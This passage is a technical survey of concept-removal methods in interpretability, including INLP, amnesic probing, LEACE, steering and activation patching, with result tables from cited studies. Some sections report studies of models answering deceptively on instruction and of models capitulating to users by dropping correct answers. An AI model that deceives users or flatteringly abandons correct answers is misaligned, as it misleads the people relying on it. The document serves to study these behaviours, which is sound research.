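The refit check trains a new probe on the ablated activations to test whether the ablation removed the concept. Jiang ran it on small models trained to track a changing state. In the Parity task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the S3 task, it combines rearrangements of three objects, where the order matters. In the Dyck task, it outputs how deeply the current bracket is nested, up to ten levels. The models had four layers of width 128 and came in five designs: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state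 instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks. Training each design on each task with four random seeds produced 60 models.

The refitted probes recovered almost all of their accuracy. On Dyck, accuracy at the transformer's first layer was 1.000 before and after the ablation. On Parity, accuracy at Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 models, removing one direction changed the refitted probe's accuracy by no more than 0.02. A probe for more than two classes has several directions, and removing all of them at once didn't prevent recovery either.

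The models' behaviour varied much more. Removing one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third on Dyck but by only 0% to 4.9% on Parity and S3. From behaviour alone, one might conclude that the models needed the label on Dyck and ignored it on the other two tasks. However, the near-zero losses are less certain than the refit results, because an appendix reports losses of 19% and 32% on Parity in a separate comparison with random directions of similar variance.

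Jiang concludes that neither a large loss nor a near-zero one shows whether the model needed the concept. This is convincing for near-zero losses, since the model could have used what remained, but too strong for large ones. If removing ŵ ruins the behaviour and removing random directions doesn't, then the model relies on something along ŵ, even if an unused copy survives elsewhere. The loss can't show whether that something is the concept or only a correlate of it.

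Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, make a related distinction. They want to know whether an existing model uses a property, not whether a newly trained one could learn to. They therefore test each intervention with validation probes trained in advance, on separate, unaltered activations. For a removal, they define

completeness = 1 − (k/(k−1)) × δ

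where k is the number of values the property can take and δ is the distance between the validation probe's probabilities and an even split. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90% after a researcher has removed grammatical number, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. A second measure, selectivity, checks that the probabilities for other properties haven't moved.

One study tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose between singular and plural verbs. Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Methods that remove a property were less reliable than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural. One reason may be that the model doesn't normally process activations with no grammatical number.

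### Iterative nullspace projection

If one direction isn't enough, a researcher can keep removing directions until no linear probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project its direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and project out its direction as well.
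4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, because the earlier ones no longer vary in the data. If û₁ to û_k are the directions found, the complete ablation is

h′ = h − Σ_i (h·û_i)û_i

In the two-copy example, the first round removes one coordinate and the second removes the other. The procedure includes the refit check, because it stops only when a freshly trained probe fails.

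The result of ablating a probe direction holds only for linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of ablation to remove gender from word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still predict it with 85.0% accuracy.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a linguistic property from BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT still predicted words, to test whether the model uses that property. They introduced two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, because losing hundreds of directions is harmful whatever they contain. The second gives the model back the correct labels for the property and retrains the output step. If performance returns, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

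With the input words visible, BERT identified 94% of them. Removing 264 directions that carried part-of-speech information lowered this to 62%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 90%. Probes also detected the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common answer. However, removing this information didn't reduce BERT's word prediction accuracy at all.

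Elazar and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.09 between probe accuracy for a property and the effect of removing that property. They tested six properties, which is too few to rule out a relationship, since only a correlation of nearly 0.9 would have been statistically significant.

INLP can also remove far too much. For grammatical dependencies (such as subject or object), it removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and restoring the labels raised accuracy only to 74%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of all the others. The table shows word prediction accuracy after each removal, with the result of removing an equal number of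 random directions in brackets. The intact model scored 94.1%.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies (41 classes) | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In two of the three cases, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so its large losses there can't be attributed to removing the property. The gentler methods always did more damage than their controls, and they removed the property about as thoroughly as INLP. Their losses were also much smaller. Removing grammatical dependencies caused a loss of 85 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

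For a concept with two classes, a single direction is enough, because making two averages equal only requires removing the difference between them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining word similarities less. LEACE makes the smallest change, on average, that achieves the same thing. With two classes, its formula reduces to

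h′ = h − [ w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ) ] Δμ, where w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here μ is the average of all activations, Σ is their covariance, and w is the weights of the covariance-adjusted probe described at the start. LEACE subtracts along the mean difference, and the probe's direction determines how much it subtracts.

LEACE also subtracts only part of an activation's deviation from the average μ, whereas the simple projection sets the component along ŵ to zero. Suppose the two classes average 49 and 51 along ŵ. The simple projection moves every activation by about 50 to remove a difference of 2, and later layers may fail because of that shift rather than because the concept is missing.

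None of these methods removes only the intended concept if the training data confounds it with something else. In the dataset described earlier, true statements tended to be shorter and the best probe weighted length twice as heavily as truth, so ablating that probe's direction would mostly remove length. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) criticised INLP and amnesic probing because probe-based removal can fail in this way.

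### What erasing a subspace costs

Jiang applied INLP to the state-tracking models and expressed the damage as a relative loss:

relative loss = (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A fall from 98% to 64% on a task with two answers is a relative loss of 0.71. On Parity and S3, where removing one direction had seemed nearly harmless, erasing the subspace caused relative losses of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while erasing random subspaces of the same size caused losses of at most 0.04.

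Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the tasks, Pythia-160M (a 12-layer transformer) and Mamba-130M (24 layers). INLP could remove up to 256 of their 768 directions. The table gives means over four seeds, with standard deviations for the loss.

| Model and task | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.024 |
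| Mamba-130M, Parity | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.103 |

The erasure was incomplete in most of these models. Probe accuracy fell to chance (0.5 on Parity and 0.09 on Dyck) in only 4 of 16 runs, even with up to 256 directions removed. A complete erasure might have caused larger losses, so Jiang treats the measured losses as lower bounds. Results also varied widely between seeds, especially for Pythia on Parity. On Dyck, much of Pythia's loss came from deleting a third of the layer, regardless of what that third contained.

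The Parity results are also less surprising than they look. The probe's target is the answer the model has to output, and Jiang erased it at or near the last layer: one of the last three in Pythia, one of the last two in Mamba, and the last in nearly all the small models. After that comes little more than a normalisation step and an output head. If the head is linear, as it usually is, removing everything a linear probe can read about the answer must ruin the output, whatever the earlier layers do. The small transformer's result on Dyck is more informative because three layers follow the erased one. Removing 32 of 128 directions there caused a relative loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

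One run contradicts the general pattern. In the last layer of a small Mamba trained on Parity, removing 23 directions with INLP lowered the probe's score to 0.514, but the model still solved the task. Because this was the last layer, the normalisation step may have recovered the answer from a nonlinear trace that a linear probe would miss.

### Where ablation does the most damage

In the steering experiments, the best layer for reading was often not the best for steering. Jiang compared reading with ablation at every layer on the Dyck task, removing one probe direction at a time. Layers are numbered from 0, and the losses are relative.

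| Model | Best layer for reading | Loss there | Layer with largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 of 0–11 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 7 | 0.30 ± 0.19 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 of 0–23 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 9 | 0.21 ± 0.23 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 of 0–23 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 19 | 0.46 ± 0.20 |

In Pythia-160M, the probe for nesting depth is most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but Jiang finds that ablating the probe direction causes the largest loss at layer 7 (0.30, compared with 0.19 at layer 11). With four seeds, that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, and choosing layer 7 because it had the largest loss biases the comparison in its favor. Mamba-130M provides much better evidence that ablation loss doesn't track probe accuracy. Its ablation loss falls from 0.46 at layer 19 to 0.01 at layer 23, while probe accuracy rises to 99.0%.

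The two layers differ in every pretrained model in the study only on Dyck, although Jiang states the claim without that restriction. On Parity and S3, both peaks in Pythia-160M were at layer 11, though the losses there were small. A newly trained probe can recover the label after one direction is ablated, so the comparison shows where the model is sensitive to that direction, not where it depends on the concept.

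Elazar and colleagues had found a similar mismatch by removing whole subspaces from each layer of BERT. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read that information accurately only in the last layers. When the words were visible, probes read it well at every layer, but removing it hurt predictions most at layer 11.

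Later layers can also restore information that an ablation removes. With the input words unmasked, removing part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in subsequent layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Removing it from a later layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. Attention can bring the information back from other tokens, and an MLP can convert a remaining nonlinear trace into a linear one. An ablation can therefore remove a concept from one layer but leave the model's behaviour unchanged because later layers restored it. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from every layer in turn.

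### Ties, mismatched activations and scale

How ties between layers are broken is one of several technical choices that can change an ablation result even when the model stays the same. On Dyck, every small model had two to four consecutive layers where probe accuracy was exactly 1.000. In the four-layer Mamba, picking the layer with the highest probe accuracy selected layer 2 for two seeds and layer 3 for the other two. Ablation lowered performance by 0.12 to 0.14 at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. Averaging the four runs gives a drop of about 0.065 with a large spread. The spread comes entirely from the tie-break, although it looks like a difference between the trained models.

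Jiang instead takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best accuracy. For Pythia-160M on Dyck, this gives a layer between 6 and 10, depending on the seed, rather than layer 11. Layer 7, which has the largest ablation loss, is in that range, so the gap between the layer chosen by probing and the layer where ablation has the largest effect depends partly, in this model, on how one chooses among layers with nearly equal accuracy.

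A researcher also has to remove the direction from the same tensor (array of activations) on which the probe was trained. This is easy to get wrong because software libraries return different things for different models. A Mamba layer returns its own output and the earlier residual stream separately, so someone who saves only the stream is one layer behind. The difference amounted to 31% of the stream's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. For Pythia, the last entry the library returns is the stream after the final normalisation, not the output of the last layer. When the direction was removed from the right tensor, the pretrained Mamba had the largest loss in the table. An earlier analysis, which used a tensor the probe hadn't been trained on, had suggested that ablation never hurts this model.

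Standardisation can cause a similar problem. If the probe was trained on coordinates divided by their standard deviations σ_i, its weights must also be divided by σ_i before the ablation. This gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary, so the direction may capture almost none of the variation in the activations. In Mamba-130M on Parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02%. Jiang treats single-direction results as uninterpretable when the variance along the direction is less than three times that along a random one.

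### Removing a truth direction

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues ablated a truth direction in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". At layer 20, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting it out changed 18.1% of the answers.

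For comparison, they removed 16 random features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many rarely active parts). This changed 0.7% of the answers, but it is a weak control because random features are mostly inactive and removing them hardly alters the activation. A better control is to remove the 16 features most closely aligned with the truth direction. This took away 14% of the activation's length but changed only 7% of the answers. Removing another 16 features, which were aligned with the direction and also strongly affected the output, took away only 6% of the length but changed 12% of the answers. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the effect.

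When Tiwari and colleagues removed this last set of features, 90 answers changed but did not become more honest. Of these, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true.

How they computed the direction matters for the other 82% of answers. They fitted the activations to two labels, whether a statement was true and whether it was phrased negatively, and kept the part due to truth. If the two labels are balanced against each other, that part is parallel to the mean difference, so removing it should prevent linear probes at that layer from detecting truth. They rejected a logistic probe because its direction depended too much on regularisation. The 30 most important features of the most strongly penalised probe and those of the unpenalised probe had an overlap of only 0.07, where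 1 means identical sets, although both probes classified at least 98% of the training data correctly. Ablating the directions of two equally accurate logistic probes could therefore give different results.

### Removing a capitulation direction

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked trivia questions, objected to the answers and recorded whether the model switched to a wrong one. For each model, they computed a direction as the mean difference between switching and holding firm, using only questions on which the model had done both. This prevents the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones. They decided in advance that a direction was usable if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70.

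In three models, they projected the direction out at every layer and tested new questions:

| Model | AUROC | Switched before | Change after ablation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only ablating the most accurate direction had a clear effect, reducing switching by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's accuracy, but not its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects the model's behavior. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the direction predicted capitulation significantly better than a shuffled-label baseline, yet removing it had no detectable effect.

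Three directions from three different models are weak evidence for that conclusion. The models differ in size and training as well as in AUROC, and the effect doesn't increase steadily with AUROC, since the direction with the middle AUROC has the least favourable result. The interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B also includes −4.8, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's interval excludes −4.8, but 13% of Llama's replies degenerated into repetition, both with and without the ablation. A fourth usable direction, in Qwen2.5 14B with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a good test, but that run was postponed to save money.

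Aamir and Bin Adil took the direction in Qwen2.5 7B from layer 19 and removed the same vector from all the other layers. This vector may not match the mean difference at those layers, so capitulation may still have been readable there. Three quarters of the switches remained after the ablation. The model may rely mostly on something else, or the ablation may have left much of the signal in place. Refitting the probe at each layer after the ablation would help to tell these explanations apart.

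## When steering and ablation disagree

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour survives without it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, so we learn more about its role from both tests than from either alone. The results are comparable only if both tests use the same direction, layer, tokens and measure of behaviour. A researcher who steers with the mean difference but ablates the probe's weights has tested two different directions, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for probing was never the best one for steering.

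### Four possible outcomes

A toy model with two coordinates can produce all four combinations of steering and ablation results. Let c be 1 in texts with the concept and −1 in texts without it. The activation is h = (h₁, h₂). Later layers compute a sum s from h, and the behaviour appears when s is above 0.5. The researcher tests the direction of h₁. Steering adds 3 to h₁ in texts without the concept, and ablation sets h₁ to 0 in texts with it.

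| Steering | Ablation | Simple mechanism | In the toy model | Other explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Sole carrier | h₁ = c, s = h₁ | The direction opens a pathway that the model doesn't normally use |
| Works | Fails | Redundant copies | h₁ = h₂ = c, s = h₁ + h₂ | The push is unnaturally large; the direction is mostly a correlate of the concept; later layers restore the concept |
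| Fails | Works | Needed but already saturated | h₁ = c, s = h₁, but c is already 1 in the steered texts | The behaviour also needs something the steered texts lack; the push is too weak; the ablation does general damage |
| Fails | Fails | Readable by-product | h₁ = h₂ = c, s = h₂ | The layer or token is wrong; opposing effects cancel; the measure misses the change |

With a sole carrier, steering raises s from −1 to 2 and ablation lowers it from 1 to 0. The direction in *From Behavior to Mechanism* comes fairly close to this case. Adding it made the 70-billion-parameter model give its unusual responses. Ablating it reduced them from 21 to 9 on 50 test prompts, and from 23 to 5 in a repeat on the other half of the data. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23. All 12 changes in the first run went the same way, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 runs. The researchers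 fitted the direction at layer 40 but removed it at all 80 layers, because later layers can otherwise write it back. Some unusual responses remained, so either the direction isn't quite the sole carrier or the fit captures the carrier imperfectly.

With redundant copies, ablation lowers s only from 2 to 1, so the behaviour continues. Steering still works because a push of 3 raises s from −2 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the untouched copy. A push of 2, the natural difference between the classes, would only bring s to 0. The mean difference would cover both copies, so removing it would stop the behaviour, unless there were more copies at other tokens or in later layers.

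*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a possible case of redundancy across layers. Adding a language direction at layer 18 of Qwen3.5 2B turned English output into text with 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. For prompts that normally produced 89% Chinese characters, ablation in early and middle layers changed little, while ablation at layer 24, the last, reduced the share to 17.6%. Later layers can recover the language information from other tokens after an early ablation, but no layers follow layer 24. The researchers don't conclude that the model strictly needs this direction, because it may default to English when the signal is missing.

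Steering can also work where ablation fails because the direction mostly captures something else. Suppose the classes differ by 1 in the coordinate that controls the behaviour and by 3 in text length, so the mean difference points along v = (1, 3)/√10. In a new text where the controlling coordinate is 1 and the length coordinate is 0, ablating v leaves the controlling coordinate at 0.9, and the behaviour continues. Steering with a push of 5 along v adds about 1.6 to that coordinate, enough to raise it from −1 to above 0.5. The researcher could mistake this for redundancy, but the model has only one copy of the controlling signal, and ablation left most of it in place because v mostly represents length.

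A saturated signal produces the reverse disagreement. If c is already 1 in every steered text, the behaviour is already present, so raising s from 1 to 4 has no visible effect. Ablation lowers s to 0 and stops the behaviour. The model works as in the sole-carrier case and only the texts differ, so steering texts without the concept would resolve the disagreement. Saturation can also be partial. If the behaviour already has a probability of 99%, steering can add at most one percentage point, however much the model depends on the direction.

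Steering can also fail because the behaviour has two requirements. If s is the smaller of h₁ and h₂, and both are −1, raising h₁ to 2 leaves s at −1. When both are 1, setting h₁ to 0 lowers s to 0 and still stops the behaviour. This may be relevant to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which could predict from the activations whether a model would answer correctly but could not make it answer correctly more often. Seven ways of choosing a direction, including probe weights, a mean difference and trained adapters, changed the outputs without a consistent gain on held-out questions. Perhaps a signal of correctness can't supply the knowledge or reasoning that a correct answer needs. But the signal could equally be a by-product, and the steering failure fits both explanations. The tests were also small. One, of an adapter that had raised its reward in training,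 used only 12 held-out tasks.

When h₁ is a by-product, later layers use h₂ instead, so neither steering nor ablating h₁ affects the output, even though a probe can read c from h₁ perfectly. Tiwari and colleagues found a partial example. They compared the 16 features most closely aligned with their truth direction with 16 that were aligned with it and also strongly affected the output. Removing the first set shifted the probe's score more (16% against 5%) but had about half as much effect on the model's answers. But when they took into account how active each feature was, they found 16 features whose removal affected both, shifting the score by 40% and changing 17.6% of the answers, the largest effect of any set of that size.

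The same experiment shows how an ablation can look harmless because its effects cancel. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features that the two rankings shared, the proportion of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. A researcher who tested only the full set would have greatly underestimated the influence of its parts.

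### Manipulation, termination and recovery

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, recommended separate tests for these different claims. They distinguish four kinds of experiment:

- Correlation measures how well a direction predicts the concept.
- Manipulation strengthens or suppresses the direction and compares the behaviour with a baseline.
- Termination removes the direction and measures the loss of performance, as a test of necessity.
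- Recovery removes the concept completely and then restores only the direction, as a test of sufficiency.

They applied the first three to directions for utility, meaning how pleasant or desirable a situation is, in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For manipulation, they cut 250 descriptions of situations in half and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier judged whether adding the direction produced the more positive continuation. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy.

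Logistic regression found the direction with the highest classification accuracy, but adding or subtracting it had little or no effect on the continuations. A direction based on the difference between prompts did well in the correlation and manipulation tests, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The mean difference did best across all three tests.

The prompt-difference direction belongs in the row where only steering works, and redundant copies could explain why ablation doesn't. But the steering and ablation experiments also used different measures. A direction could make continuations more cheerful without helping the model judge which of two situations is better. To rule this out, the researchers would have to measure both outcomes after each intervention.

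A recovery experiment could help distinguish redundant copies from a by-product. In the toy model, a researcher would set both coordinates to 0 and then restore only h₁ in texts where c is 1. If the coordinates are redundant copies, s rises to 1 and the behaviour returns, but if h₁ is a by-product, s stays at 0. Unlike a strong push, this returns h₁ to a value it normally takes. On a real model, it is difficult to remove the concept completely, since a refitted probe often still finds it after an ablation.

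### Replacing a whole activation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang used it on the fine-tuned Mamba-130M, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23. The experiment paired inputs that had different correct answers at a position in the middle of the sequence. While the model processed the "corrupted" input, Jiang replaced its layer-22 activation at that position with the one from the "clean" input. The recovery is

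r = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupted) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupted)

where ℓ is the model's score for the clean input's answer. If that score is 5 on the clean input, −3 on the corrupted input and 4.8 after patching, then r is 7.8/8, or 97.5%.

Average recovery was 97.5% on Parity (with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over four training seeds and 200 pairs per seed) and 98.4% on the bracket task. Yet on Parity, removing the probe's single direction at any layer reduced the model's accuracy above chance by at most 0.2%.

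The two results are compatible because the interventions differ so much in size. Patching replaces all 768 coordinates, including every copy of the answer and everything else that differs between the two inputs, while steering changes the activation along only one direction. The success of patching shows that the activation as a whole nearly determines the output, but not which direction carries the answer. Removing one direction leaves the other 767 dimensions in place, and a wider erasure at layers 22 and 23 caused large losses. The ablated direction also had no more variance than a random one, so its near-zero result is weak evidence.

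The high recovery is also less surprising because only one layer follows layer 22, so most of the computation is finished. High recovery still isn't guaranteed, because that last layer receives the corrupted input at all other positions. At layer 23, recovery is 100% by construction.

### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

A narrower form of patching replaces only the component along a direction v of length 1:

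h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Here h_B is the activation being changed and h_A supplies the new value. Taking the component's value from a real text avoids the unnaturally large changes made in some steering experiments. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this method can still give misleading results.

Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The signal travels through h₃. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines h₁ and h₂. Patching along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, although h₃ hasn't changed. The patch has this effect because h₁ differs between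 the two inputs, and patching that difference along v also changes h₂.

Ablation doesn't reveal the problem in this network. Removing the component along v changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output 0 for every x. Adding a multiple of v also changes the output, and x can be recovered exactly from v·h = x/√2. The direction succeeds at reading, steering, patching and ablation, even though the network normally sends its signal through a coordinate where v is zero. So even when steering and ablation both work, the direction may not be the only one carrying the signal.

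Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer language model. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands something over, and it had to name the recipient, Mary, whose name had appeared only once. The researchers searched for a direction that would make the model prefer the other name and tried it inside the MLP of layer 8, before its output step, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the two names. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

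| What the patch replaced | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that the output step ignores, and replacing the whole activation slightly widened the gap. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output and can supply the misleading variation. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues recommend working there because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it. Most probe directions come from the residual stream, so the problem is less likely for them,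 but it is still possible. The residual-stream test also only approximated the part of the direction that later components read, based on the three attention heads that mainly do this task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that such directions reflect how a network distributes its computation. For example, one could also describe the small network's output as x − x + x, with pathways that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in this example, because rotating the hidden values swaps the directions' roles. But they think cancelling pathways are an unlikely explanation in GPT-2, partly because they still found a misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

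Wu and colleagues also object that the check rejects good directions. Even h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect in the small network when they patch just the part that affects the output. That figure depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. If the part is rescaled to length 1, it has the full effect, but so does the corresponding part of the misleading direction, so the check can't separate the two in this network. Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component that changes the scores by nearly half still matters, because several components share this task.

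### Two meanings of "ablation"

Researchers also use "ablation" for dropping a layer from a probe's inputs and retraining the probe. This tests whether the probe needs that layer, but not whether the model does, because the model runs unchanged. Removing a direction inside the model, by contrast, changes the activations that later layers receive, so it can change the model's behaviour.

Dropping a layer from a probe's inputs and ablating a coordinate of that layer inside the model can have opposite effects on accuracy. In the earlier example, the probe subtracts an early layer's noise from a later layer. Dropping the early layer from the inputs lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 69%, although that layer carries no signal. Setting the noisy coordinate to 0 inside the model at the early layer instead keeps the noise from reaching the later layer, and a probe on the later layer alone becomes 97.7%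 accurate.

The reverse mismatch is probably more common. When neighbouring layers hold nearly the same vector, dropping one of them hardly affects a retrained all-layer probe. Ablating the concept inside the model at that layer may still stop the behaviour, because later layers compute from the altered vector. Comparing one-layer and all-layer probes therefore can't show which layers the model uses.

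### Intervening with an all-layer probe

The direction of an all-layer probe has an entry for every coordinate of every layer, so a researcher can't add it whole at any one layer. The researcher has to split it into one slice w_l per layer and apply each slice at its own layer:

h′_l = h_l + α_l w_l/‖w_l‖

For ablation, the researcher removes the component along w_l at each layer l. The original probe's score is then b for every text, but the concept may survive in a combination that the probe didn't use. For a refit check, the researcher therefore has to train a new probe on all the altered layers together.

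Dividing each slice by its length matters because a probe can give smaller weights to layers with larger activations. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's and its weights are one tenth as large, adding the raw weights would shift its activations a hundred times less, relative to their size, than the other layer's.

Pushes also accumulate in the residual stream. With the same push at all 32 layers and no cancellation, the last layer would receive 32 times the intended amount. Zou and colleagues warn that changes at earlier layers can also weaken the effect of vectors computed in advance for later ones. They therefore alter the earliest layer first, recompute the next layer's vector from the altered run, and repeat this for each later layer. Their vectors come from contrasting prompts and can change with each input, but a fixed probe slice isn't automatically recomputed.

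The noise-subtraction example shows that steering at one layer can cancel steering at another. Its probe gives the later coordinate a weight of 1 and the early one a weight of −1, so steering along both slices subtracts α at the early layer and adds α at the later one. The early subtraction carries forward, so the later coordinate doesn't change. The probe's score rises by α only because the early coordinate has fallen. If the model's behaviour depends on the later coordinate, steering fails even though the probe detects the concept almost perfectly.

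Slices from other layers without signal may consist only of estimation error. In the earlier example with one informative layer, 31 noise layers and 1,000 training texts, the informative slice had a length of about 2.85 and each noise slice about 2.02. If a researcher applies the slices at these lengths, 94% of the total squared length is in layers without signal. The noise slices have no known connection with the concept, but even a random direction can change a model's output. Adding them may weaken the intended effect, damage fluency or produce the behaviour through an unrelated mechanism.

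A mean difference computed separately at each layer is easier to interpret than the slices of a joint probe. The researcher can limit the intervention to layers where that direction predicts the concept on held-out data, and compare the result with the effect of random directions of the same lengths at the same layers. If adding the slices from the remaining layers changes the behaviour further, that change needs a separate explanation, because the mean difference did not predict the concept at those layers.
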